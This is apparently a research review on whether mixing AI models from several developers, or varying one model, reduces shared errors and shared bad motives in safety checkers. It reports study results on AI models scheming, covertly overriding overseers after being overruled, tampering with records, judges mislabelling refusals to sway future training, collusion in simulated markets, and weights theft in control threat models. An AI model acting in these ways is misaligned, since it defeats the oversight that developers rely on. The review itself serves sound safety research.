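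Different models also tend to make similar errors on open-ended numerical questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models, compared with 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model. Whether models belonged to the same family made no clear difference, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation.

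The highest figures come from a narrow statistical task in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), where the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.96 over 34 quantities. Part of this correlation arose because the models tended to give a variable's overall link with an outcome when the task called for its effect with other variables held fixed. Removing this shared error lowered the correlations on real data, but they persisted on a randomised test.

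*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found that the errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12, while those of the weaker models correlated at 0.90 on average. Claude and Gemini were also the two best performers, which runs against the trend Kim and Goel found. Correlations measured on one kind of work may not predict those on another well.

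Chen also found that every model in a larger pool of 67, from 21 companies, was wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. Because the count is small, Chen gives a range of 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1 per cent. Correlations between pairs cannot fully determine how often three or more models fail together, so a defender with a large panel needs to count joint failures directly.

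### Why models err alike

Training data is the obvious possible cause, since the large developers all draw on much the same public internet. Spiro offers some indirect evidence. Across five subject areas, the models' average bias towards "yes" had a correlation of 0.87 with that of human forecasters on questions settled before the release of ChatGPT. This would be expected if the models had absorbed the bias from human writing, but five data points are too few to establish that they did.

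Models also made some of the same mistakes in a test of more obscure knowledge. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), models from four developers answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172. Gaps or errors in shared training material could explain this, but Jo and colleagues' objection also applies. Facts that are rare in the training data are also hard for a language model, so the two explanations may be impossible to separate.

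The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports more signs of copying in base models than in fine-tuned ones, and suggests that fine-tuning can make models less alike. It measured how similar the models' responses were and whether the models could be tricked into misstating their identity. Fine-tuning could plausibly make models sound different while they still make the same mistakes.

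Sharing an architecture adds 7.6 points in Kim and colleagues' regression, but much of that effect is probably due to shared lineage. Many entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard are other people's fine-tuned versions of a few well-known base models, so two entries with the same architecture are often built on the same base model.

Studies that isolate the effect of a model's design suggest that changing the design alone adds little diversity. Goel and colleagues looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use, and concluded that switching to it may not add enough diversity. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that small models of three designs, including Mamba, passed through the same phases of behaviour when trained on the same text in the same order. That experiment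 did not compare the models' mistakes on a task, so it is only indirect evidence.

Distillation is the most direct way for one company's errors to reach another's model, because the student model learns the teacher's wrong answers along with the right ones. Two companies that distil from the same teacher can end up with the same errors without exchanging data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that models sometimes reproduce their training data, so the student may also pick up some of the teacher's.

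*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) distilled 20 student models from one teacher, and the students closely matched both the teacher and one another. Conditions were close to ideal for copying, because all 20 students had the same starting parameters and saw the same teacher outputs. Companies that distil from a rival start from different models and add their own data. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), which studies how distillation makes AI agents use tools in similar ways, cites earlier findings that distillation can make language models more uniform.

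Nobody outside the companies knows how common distillation between them is. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* found strong signs of it in most of the models tested, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. Its identity test, which uses prompts to trick a model into naming another company's product, is open to doubt. The prompts that succeed sometimes involve role play, and a model could also pick up the wrong name from chatbot transcripts on the web.

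Models might also become more similar because they get better at describing the same world. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that capable models converge on similar internal representations even when they learn from different kinds of data. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calibrated the usual similarity measures and found no systematic rise in overall similarity as models get larger. However, larger models increasingly matched in which items they represented as close neighbours. This could matter for checkers, because two models that both place a malicious file near the same harmless ones would probably both pass it.

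Some of the similarity between accurate models' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are recorded as making the same mistake. If the key is wrong on 2 per cent of a test's questions, those questions account for up to 4 per cent of the errors of a model that scores 50 per cent, but up to 20 per cent of the errors of a model that scores 90 per cent.

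### From exam questions to defensive work

Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that models share. Chen gave 52 models graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and at least one model was right on each of the 130 questions that all 52 had answered. Chen then removed the options from the same questions and asked for written answers, which a panel of five models graded. Every model was wrong on the same 10 of the 79 questions with complete grades (12.7 per cent).

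Guessing explains much of the difference between the multiple-choice and written versions. With four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. If 52 models guessed independently, the chance that all would be wrong is about one in three million. Searching for flaws in a program is more like the written version, because code does not come with a short list of places where the flaw might be. Chen tried 18 models on 63 hard programming-contest problems, five of which no model solved.

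Many checkers instead give one of two verdicts, safe or dangerous. Each input then has only one wrong answer, so two checkers that are both wrong always agree, and Kim and colleagues' measure would always be 100 per cent. Their figure of 60 per cent therefore cannot be used as the correlation in the two-checker formula. A defender needs to know how often both checkers miss the same threat and how often both raise a false alarm about the same safe input. Counts of the bugs that different models find in the same code are closer to this information.

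Real traffic rarely comes with correct answers to check models against. Gorbett and colleagues partly get around this by giving both models a claim and its opposite separately. If both models label "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, they must have made the same mistake, whichever claim is false. The method gives only a minimum count of shared mistakes, because it misses cases where both models consistently label the same false claim as true and its opposite as false.

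Leaderboard answers are more useful for spotting models that are related in ways not publicly known. A buyer can give two candidate checkers the same few thousand questions and measure how often their wrong answers match. A figure like the 99.87 per cent for text-unicorn and Palmyra would be a strong reason to treat the two candidates as one model, whatever their makers disclose about their training.

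Leaderboard averages do not account for an attacker who chooses the inputs. In the earlier example, each checker missed 4 per cent of ordinary threats and 64 per cent of hard ones, and two checkers used together missed 4.2 per cent of all threats. An attacker who learned to produce only hard threats would get past both checkers 41 per cent of the time.

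## Does using several developers' models protect against shared bad motives?

How often two developers' models get the same exam questions wrong is a poor guide to whether the models share a bad motive. Two models could share a hidden aim but get different questions wrong, or miss the same questions because they have the same gaps in knowledge, even though their aims differ.

Researchers also have far fewer observations of motives than of mistakes. Each exam question is another chance to see whether two models err together, but a motive belongs to the whole model. Cleo Nardo's *The Case for Mixed Deployment* quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as saying that probably fewer than one in a hundred Google employees are spies, whereas the copies of one AI model are probably either all scheming or all honest. Scheming means secretly pursuing an aim that the developers did not intend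 while appearing to cooperate. Ten thousand copies of a model therefore count as one observation, and there are only a handful of frontier developers whose models could provide more.

Researchers could get better evidence by putting many separately trained models in situations where misbehaviour would serve some aim, and recording which models misbehave in the same situations. The tests would also need to predict behaviour in untested situations, and the evidence on whether they can is conflicting. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored models on 37 behaviours and found that one general factor explained 60.2 per cent of the variation. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.107 between models' scores on different alignment tests. If scores on different tests are so weakly related, two models that both fail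 a test of deception may not share any wider disposition.

### The case for mixed deployment

Nardo considers a company that has several AI models and cannot be sure that any of them is honest. The company has the best chance of avoiding schemers entirely if it runs many copies of its most trusted model, but the best chance of having at least some honest models if it runs a mixture.

Whether a mixture of developers' models is safer than a single trusted model depends on how danger grows with the share of schemers. An honest minority might be enough to prevent a catastrophe. It could point out a backdoor that the schemers had approved, or show what models can really do on a test where the schemers deliberately underperform. Even if honest and scheming models merely accused each other, people would learn that at least one of them was lying. If an honest minority is enough, danger stays low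 until nearly all the models are schemers, and the mixture is safer. But a scheming minority might be enough to cause a catastrophe by copying itself to outside servers, leaking secrets or corrupting the data that trains later models, in which case the single trusted model is safer.

Nardo's worked example has ten types of model, one trusted and nine suspicious. There is a 20 per cent chance that all ten scheme and a 20 per cent chance that none do. In the remaining 60 per cent of cases, each type schemes or not independently of the others, with a probability of 10 per cent for the trusted type and 20 per cent for each suspicious one. If s is the share of deployed models that scheme, the chance of catastrophe is s^η, where a larger η means that danger rises more steeply as s approaches 1. Overall:

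probability of catastrophe = 0.2 + 0.6 × (average of s^η in the independent case)

If the company deploys only the trusted model, s is either 0 or 1, so η makes no difference and the result is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, or 26 per cent. For η = 5, the best mixture gives the trusted type about 19 per cent of the deployment and each suspicious type 9 per cent. If two suspicious types scheme, s is 0.18 and the danger is 0.18⁵, or about 0.0002. Averaged over every combination, the independent case adds just over 0.1 percentage points to the total, which is about 20 per cent.

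The same formula shows how the mixture performs when danger grows in other ways.

| How danger grows with the share of schemers | Trusted model only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| With its fifth power (η = 5) | 26% | 20% |
| With its square (η = 2) | 26% | 23% |
| In proportion (η = 1) | 26% | 31% |
| One scheming type is enough | 26% | 73% |

Nardo thinks one good model is more likely to be enough for safety than one bad model is for catastrophe, and so recommends mixing models. The table shows that the danger does not have to rise very steeply for this recommendation to be right, but also that following it could do serious harm if it is wrong.

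A company could get most of the benefit with fewer than ten suppliers. With η = 5, an equal split between the trusted type and one suspicious type already lowers the risk to about 22 per cent.

Almost all of the remaining 20 per cent is the assumed chance that every type schemes, which no mixture can reduce. Nardo chose that figure for illustration. If it were 60 per cent, and the independent case were reduced to 20 per cent, the mixture would lower the risk only from 62 to 60 per cent. The value of mixing developers' models therefore depends heavily on how likely the models are to share bad motives.

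### Models that act and models that check

One commenter on Nardo's article liked the recommendation but doubted the reasoning. Suppose a company's only model has an even chance of being bad, and a bad model would have a 30 per cent chance of stealing its own weights (the trained parameters). The risk of theft is then 15 per cent. If the company splits the work between a good model and a bad one, a bad model is certainly present, so the split lowers the risk only if it cuts that model's chance of success to below 15 per cent. Halving the bad model's opportunities would probably help little. Having a capable good model watch it might help more, but the commenter was unsure whether it would help enough. The commenter proposed an experiment in which defenders receive two powerful models, either of which may be bad, and must get useful code from them without letting a backdoor through.

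The commenter's more important point was that a company can give the models different jobs, with the least suspicious one doing the work and the others checking it. A bad checker probably has little opportunity to do harm if the acting model is good. If the acting model is bad, a checker of another type may still be good, whereas a copy of the acting model would be bad too.

Nardo's numbers can be used to estimate how much this separation could achieve. Suppose the trusted model does all the work, one suspicious type checks it, and a good checker always stops a bad actor. Catastrophe then requires both to be bad, which has a probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 21 per cent. If a good checker stops a bad actor only half the time, the probability is about 24 per cent. Both figures are below 26 per cent, and neither assumes that danger rises steeply with the share of schemers. The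 case for mixing checkers is therefore stronger than the case for mixing the models that act, as long as the checkers can raise an alarm but cannot change the code or data.

Another commenter noted that developers' models differ in ability. If one company's model is far ahead of the rest, a second copy of it may check it better than a weaker model from another company would, even though the copy would share any bad motive. A third commenter asked what would happen if schemers from different developers had similar aims and colluded.

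### Could different systems collude?

Nardo's example treats schemers of different types as no less dangerous than schemers of one type. This may be too pessimistic, because schemers of different types might have conflicting aims or fail to coordinate. Drexler goes further in *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that people can readily prevent collusion even among superintelligent AI systems that answer questions. He restates the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

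Collusion is easiest among a few similar participants who communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can succeed even if some refuse to join. Drexler proposes reversing these conditions. Designers can use many systems with different training and opposed roles, some proposing answers and others looking for faults. They can limit communication between the systems, have each one answer without memory of earlier questions, and withhold information about the wider situation. They can also design the process so that a single honest critic can expose a deception. If each of 20 critics independently had a 90 per cent chance of joining a conspiracy, all 20 would join only 12 per cent of the time.

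Critics reply that such decisions would not be independent. If 20 systems far more capable than their overseers would all gain by cooperating, each could work out that the others knew this too. They might not need to communicate, because each could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate and join if the chance was high enough. The probability that all 20 join could then be close to 90 per cent.

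Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail do not refute him. Those examples still matter to a defender, who needs to know whether a particular arrangement works. Using three companies' models as checkers meets few of Drexler's conditions, because three is a small number and the models were probably trained on much of the same text. His critics assume that each system has lasting aims that cooperation would serve, but a system built to answer one question at a time may not have such aims.

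In the closest experiments, reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set prices in a simulated market. Two agents told to value long-term profit settled on prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The excess rose to 36 per cent with three agents but fell to 3 per cent with five. Pairing a language model with a simple trial-and-error learning program reduced the two-agent excess to between 2 and 8 per cent, but pairing a larger language model with a smaller one left it at 21 per cent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) cites this work in recommending a mix of model providers. However, the main pricing experiments used agents based on one model, DeepSeek-R1, so they did not test that recommendation.

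Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether mixing developers' models reduces collusion, using inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly. Gemini sellers captured 72 per cent, DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent and GPT sellers none. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. The only mixed market that was significantly less collusive had one model from each developer. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than uniform markets of the same models.

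These results suggest that models from different companies can coordinate. But the agents were openly pursuing a goal the researchers had given them, and they could watch one another's prices for 200 rounds. A checker that gives one verdict without seeing the other checkers' verdicts has much less opportunity to coordinate.

### Hidden traits and shared ancestry

Models can also come to share a motive through training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that contained nothing but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student often came to prefer owls too, although its training data never mentioned them. Cloud's team found this effect,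 which they call subliminal learning, only when teacher and student had the same base model.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the proposed explanation for subliminal learning. If a student model starts from the same parameters as its teacher, learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. The same outputs need not have this effect on a model with different parameters.

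Some later experiments support this limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences in either direction between Alibaba's Qwen and the open-weight model OLMo. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher skilled at counting letters passed on some of that skill to a student with the same base model. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, while a control scored 9.3 per cent.

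Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer between unlike models, although it was usually much weaker. They used small research models and compared each student with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. When teacher and student shared a base model from the Pythia family, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting parameters and had seen their training data in a different order, 19 per cent did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A few of these students changed much more, by up to 61 points.

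The advantage of a different base model largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word or word fragment. In 13 of 30 pairings, a teacher with a different base model then passed on more of its preference than one with the student's own base. A company that trains on the text of a rival's answers therefore has some protection from the rival's hidden traits, but one that trains on the full probabilities, such as those from an open-weight model, may have little.

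Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) call it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model. Feng and colleagues attribute part of that result to poorly chosen training settings and find that more data strengthens the effect, but their results also varied widely with the method. After training on one set of numbers, a student model named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time with full fine-tuning and 87 per cent with the smallest LoRA add-on. Most of this research concerns harmless preferences, so it is uncertain whether a disposition to ignore threats would spread in the same way.

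Using models with separate ancestry also doesn't protect against causes of bad motives that affect every developer. One such cause is training that rewards something other than what the developer wants. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that because such causes are not specific to one company's methods, serious misalignment in any frontier model is evidence about the others. Another possible cause is the public text that developers share as training data, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that writing about AI can make models misaligned. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found a similar pattern in models' opinions, with most pairs of models leaning the same way across topics and models from the same family doing so more strongly.

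### What tests across developers have found

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) reported in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* that Claude models were slightly better than its own at obeying a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them. Claude models were less resistant than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's tests found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini willing to help with serious misuse, including bioweapons. Claude models were more successful at subtle sabotage. Both companies' models were at times sycophantic, agreeing with users to please them and even endorsing harmful decisions.

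A model's developer was a poor predictor of its results on OpenAI's scheming tests. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, while OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did worse. The comparisons are rough, partly because OpenAI developed some of its test prompts by attacking its own models.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from six developers. In one simulation, a model working at an AI company had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and been overruled. Models from several developers were willing to override the team, but few hid it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 took covert action once. The other ten models never acted covertly in 200 runs, but many of them interfered without permission and told the team, including Claude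 Opus 4.6 in 13 runs, DeepSeek V4 in 8 and GPT-5.5 in 7.

Models from one company could also differ greatly. In a simulated fraud, Gemini 3 Flash tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs, while the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

The most direct evidence about checkers comes from an experiment in which models judged whether another model had followed its instructions. In all 18 transcripts, a Claude model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the judges that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62 to 86 per cent of cases, compared with 1 to 14 per cent for judges from four other developers. When the researchers said that the "compliant" label would be penalised instead, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate on the same transcripts fell from 74 to 3 per cent. The model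 could evidently recognise a refusal, and the expected consequences changed its verdict.

A second Claude model would have been a poor safeguard here, much worse than a judge from another developer. But Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models often defend, and did not search as hard for values that might sway other developers' models. Those models might mislabel transcripts just as often when their own values were involved.

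## Can random seeds, fine-tuning and prompts supply diversity cheaply?

A defender with only one good model can make several checkers from it by sampling its answers more than once, changing its prompt or fine-tuning it in different ways. These methods cost far less than training a new base model, but they help only if the variants miss different threats.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that changing the random seed can be enough to produce such models. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

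Fifty separately trained copies of the same image classifier averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies typically disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary photographs and on 51 per cent of a harder set showing everyday objects in unusual settings.

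That second figure overstates the useful diversity. The copies were right on only 26 per cent of the harder photographs but agreed on 49 per cent, so two copies must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23 per cent.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a similar mixture in BERT, an early language model from Google. They fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting parameters of the final layer. All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the ordinary test. But on pairs that swapped subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor), accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

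All 100 copies were also wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary examples. That is 5.4 per cent of the test, or about a third of a typical copy's errors. Some of the 526 were probably mislabelled, but no vote among the copies could have corrected the rest.

Newer models also vary from run to run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across repeated fine-tuning runs on the same data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the spread between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

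However, models with different test scores may not differ much. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that error rates across 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. The estimated standard deviation on unlimited test data was only 0.21 points, so most of the apparent variation came from the small test set. For the larger version, nearly all the variation was real. A defender who picks variants because they scored differently on a few hundred threats may therefore end up with checkers that hardly differ.

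### Unlucky runs and missing data

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study when a developer with a single dataset can train several models that rarely all fail on the same input. Retraining with new random seeds helps when a model fails because of the learner's internal randomness, since many other seeds would have given the right answer. If the dataset lacks the necessary information, every rerun is likely to fail.

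Suppose one threat in 1,000 is of a rare type, and a developer trains checkers on 1,000 randomly chosen threats. The chance that the sample contains none of the rare type is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If it contains none, all the checkers may miss that type, even if the developer trains a hundred of them. With 2,000 examples the chance falls to 14 per cent, and getting it below 1 per cent takes about 4,600. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some learning problems no training method can avoid this need for more data.

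Separate datasets help here mainly because they contain more data in total. If three developers each collect their own 1,000 threats, the chance that all three miss the rare type is 0.37³, or 5 per cent, the same as for one developer who collects 3,000.

Splitting a fixed dataset can still reduce shared errors of other kinds. Cohen and colleagues cite a result that two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than a single model trained on all the data fails. The result applies when some rule available to the learner is perfectly accurate, which is rarely true of real threats. It also doesn't compare the two models with a pair that had different seeds but were both trained on all the data.

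For failures caused by internal randomness, the theory is more encouraging. It concerns learners that are replicable, meaning that with the seed fixed, retraining on fresh data from the same source almost always gives the same answer. Let q be the chance that one training run produces a checker that misses a particular threat, and ρ the chance that fresh data changes the answer. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the datasets that the developer might have drawn:

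chance that all k reruns miss the threat ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, the chance that five reruns all miss the threat is at most 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent, for at least 90 per cent of datasets. Stability produces diversity here because, if the data hardly affect the answer, most of the remaining failures must come from the seed, which the developer can change at will. But replicable learning needs much more data than ordinary learning, and the usual ways of training language models need not be replicable. Cohen and colleagues consider it more efficient to give each model its own data, unless the developer wants replicability for another reason.

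Rerunning fine-tuning also cannot fix failures that come from a shared base model. Suppose that one base model in ten has a blind spot for a certain threat. Checkers fine-tuned from such a base miss the threat 95 per cent of the time, while checkers fine-tuned from the others miss it 5 per cent of the time. A single checker from a randomly chosen base misses it 14 per cent of the time. Three checkers from separately trained bases all miss it 0.14³, or 0.3 per cent, of the time. If the three share a base, they all miss it 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.95³, or 8.6 per cent, of the time. This is Eckhardt and Lee's argument about hard inputs, with the base model in place of the input's difficulty.

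### How early the variants diverge

These results suggest that variants will differ more if their training diverges earlier. Kinship, a proposed measure of how late two models diverge, is the fraction of training steps they share before doing so. It is 1 for two copies of a finished model and 0 for two models trained separately from the start. The table lists the cheap sources of variation from latest divergence to earliest.

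| What varies | When the variants diverge | Effect on shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | After training (kinship 1) | Slight in medical diagnosis, large in mathematics |
| Prompt | After training (kinship 1) | Usually slight, larger for a sceptical role |
| Fine-tuning data | During fine-tuning | Less influence on a model's biases than the base model |
| Fine-tuning objective | During fine-tuning | Uncertain, though objectives matter in full training |
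| Continued pretraining | Before fine-tuning | Failed to fill a gap in small experimental models |

In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) had copies of one language model act as a panel of medical specialists. Errors correlated at 0.690 between copies with the same prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each next word). The correlation was 0.677 when the temperature differed and 0.648 when the persona differed. If two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of threats had these correlations, giving them different personas would cut the share of threats that both miss only from 7.2 to 6.8 per cent. The panel found more of the correct diagnoses than a single copy for all but the smallest model tested, but its members also debated and voted over several rounds.

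Some prompts diversify a model's errors more than others. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), one model played an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic while judging whether evidence supported a claim. The advocate's and expert's errors correlated at between 0.67 and 0.93, depending on the dataset. The sceptic's errors correlated with the advocate's at only 0.29 on one of the harder datasets. Telling a model to look for faults therefore seems more useful than giving it another profession, although a sceptic may simply trade misses for false alarms. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025), neither personas nor temperature reliably improved how accurately six models categorised text.

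Mathematics is an exception. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that repeated attempts by the same model at a temperature of 1.0 were not positively correlated, so varied prompts had no such correlation to remove, and they lowered the score. The wrong answers were scattered over many values, so they rarely outvoted the right one. When a checker can give only two verdicts, its errors cannot scatter like this. Searching for software bugs may be closer to mathematics, because each run can explore different code.

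Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effect of fine-tuning data from that of the base model. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo and T5, on each model's instruction data, using three seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment described by its survival rate to the same treatment described by its death rate.

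The models' patterns of bias grouped more clearly by base model than by fine-tuning data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped a great deal. The researchers found the same pattern with Llama 2 and Mistral. They did not study missed threats, which may depend more on fine-tuning data.

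Reward models, which score another model's answers during its training, are a closer parallel to defence. They resemble checkers under attack, because the model in training learns to do whatever raises its score, including exploiting their mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a base model with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times to make reward models. They used these to choose the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones. The chosen summaries won 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with five built from the same pretrained copy, and 90 per cent with five built from different copies.

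But even the separately pretrained reward models shared some faults. In a test with a chatbot, they tended to give higher scores to answers written as lists. After training against the ensemble, the chatbot used lists in about half of its answers, compared with roughly 8 per cent of those in the human preference data. An attacker who can keep probing a set of checkers could find their shared weaknesses in the same way.

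The evidence on training objectives comes from image models. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 of them and found that errors overlapped most between models that differed only in their seed. Errors overlapped less between models that differed in training settings, and the overlap fell further with differences in architecture, then objective, then dataset. A developer could vary the objective in fine-tuning by rewarding one checker only for its verdicts and another for its written reasoning as well. But the models in the study had different objectives throughout training, so the results do not show whether the fine-tuning objective matters more than the fine-tuning data.

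*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that early differences persist. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distances between them, and varied only the seed. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles, using cities either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested them on mixtures of the two. The models had similar losses (the error measure used in training) after pretraining, but their accuracy on the mixtures ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. When they repeated the fine-tuning with other seeds, accuracy varied much less than that for most of the models they tried.

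Yang and Park also pretrained models on data that never related the two groups of cities, then supplied the missing relations afterwards. None of the 25 runs learned to generalise across the groups. This is a reason not to rely on continued pretraining to fill a gap, although a large language model may absorb new material better than these small ones.

Kinship is only a rough guide to whether checkers will fail together, because it doesn't account for the data the models were trained on. The 278 models had a kinship of 0, yet none of them could learn a fact that was missing from their shared data. The same applies to two companies' models trained on much the same public text. A defender needs to know both when the models diverged and how much their training data overlapped.

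### What separate training runs cost

Kinship also gives a simple estimate of training cost. Suppose that k models share a fraction κ of their training and that every step costs the same. Measured in complete training runs, the total cost is:

κ + k(1 − κ)

Training five models takes as much compute as 5 full training runs if they share nothing, 3 if they diverge halfway and 1.04 if they share 99 per cent of their training. A developer that wants several models of its own therefore has a strong reason to vary only the last stages of training.

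However, late variants can be poor value even at that price. In the earlier example, ten checkers fine-tuned from one randomly chosen base would all miss the threat 6 per cent of the time, because the blind spot would make nearly all of them fail at once. Two checkers from separately trained bases would both miss it only 2 per cent of the time. Running two checkers would also cost less than running ten, since every checker has to process every input. Any hidden trait in a shared base can also reach every variant.

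Most defenders do not have to pay for pretraining, because they can rent other companies' models or download open-weight ones. Fine-tuning five existing base models of similar size once each costs about as much as fine-tuning one of them five times. The main obstacles to using several base models are then the extra work of maintaining them and any differences in ability. The high cost of separate pretraining falls mainly on developers that need a second, separately pretrained model of their own, for instance because they cannot give a rival's model access to their confidential code.

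Before paying for another base model, a defender can fine-tune the current one with several seeds and test the copies on known threats. If some copies catch a threat that others miss, combining them may be enough. If every copy misses it, the defender probably needs new training data or a different base model.

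## Can specialist and classical machine-learning systems catch what large models miss?

A defender who needs a different kind of checker can also use systems other than general-purpose language models. Security companies used machine learning to find malicious software (malware) years before ChatGPT, and some developers now build smaller language models only for security work. Most of these systems can do far less than frontier models, so their value depends on whether they catch threats that frontier models miss.

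### How a malware classifier works

EMBER is a series of public datasets for training classifiers to detect malware. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version, which covers more than 3.2 million files. A program converts each file into 2,568 numbers without running the file. Some describe the whole file, such as its size and entropy. Entropy measures how random the bytes look and is high for compressed or encrypted content. Other numbers record whether the file contains any of 76 text patterns, how large its sections are and whether its digital signature is self-signed. Another 88 record problems in parsing the file, because malware often breaks the rules of its file format.

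A decision tree turns these numbers into a score through a series of tests. It might check whether the file's entropy is above a certain value and, if so, whether the file has a signature. During training, an algorithm picks the tests and cut-off values that best separate malware from harmless files. A single tree makes many errors, so a method called gradient boosting builds many trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the remaining errors. The classifier adds up the trees' scores and flags the file if the total is above a threshold. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the original EMBER classifier caught about 93 per cent of malware with false alarms on fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless files. When the limit on false alarms was 1 per cent, it caught more than 98 per cent of malware.

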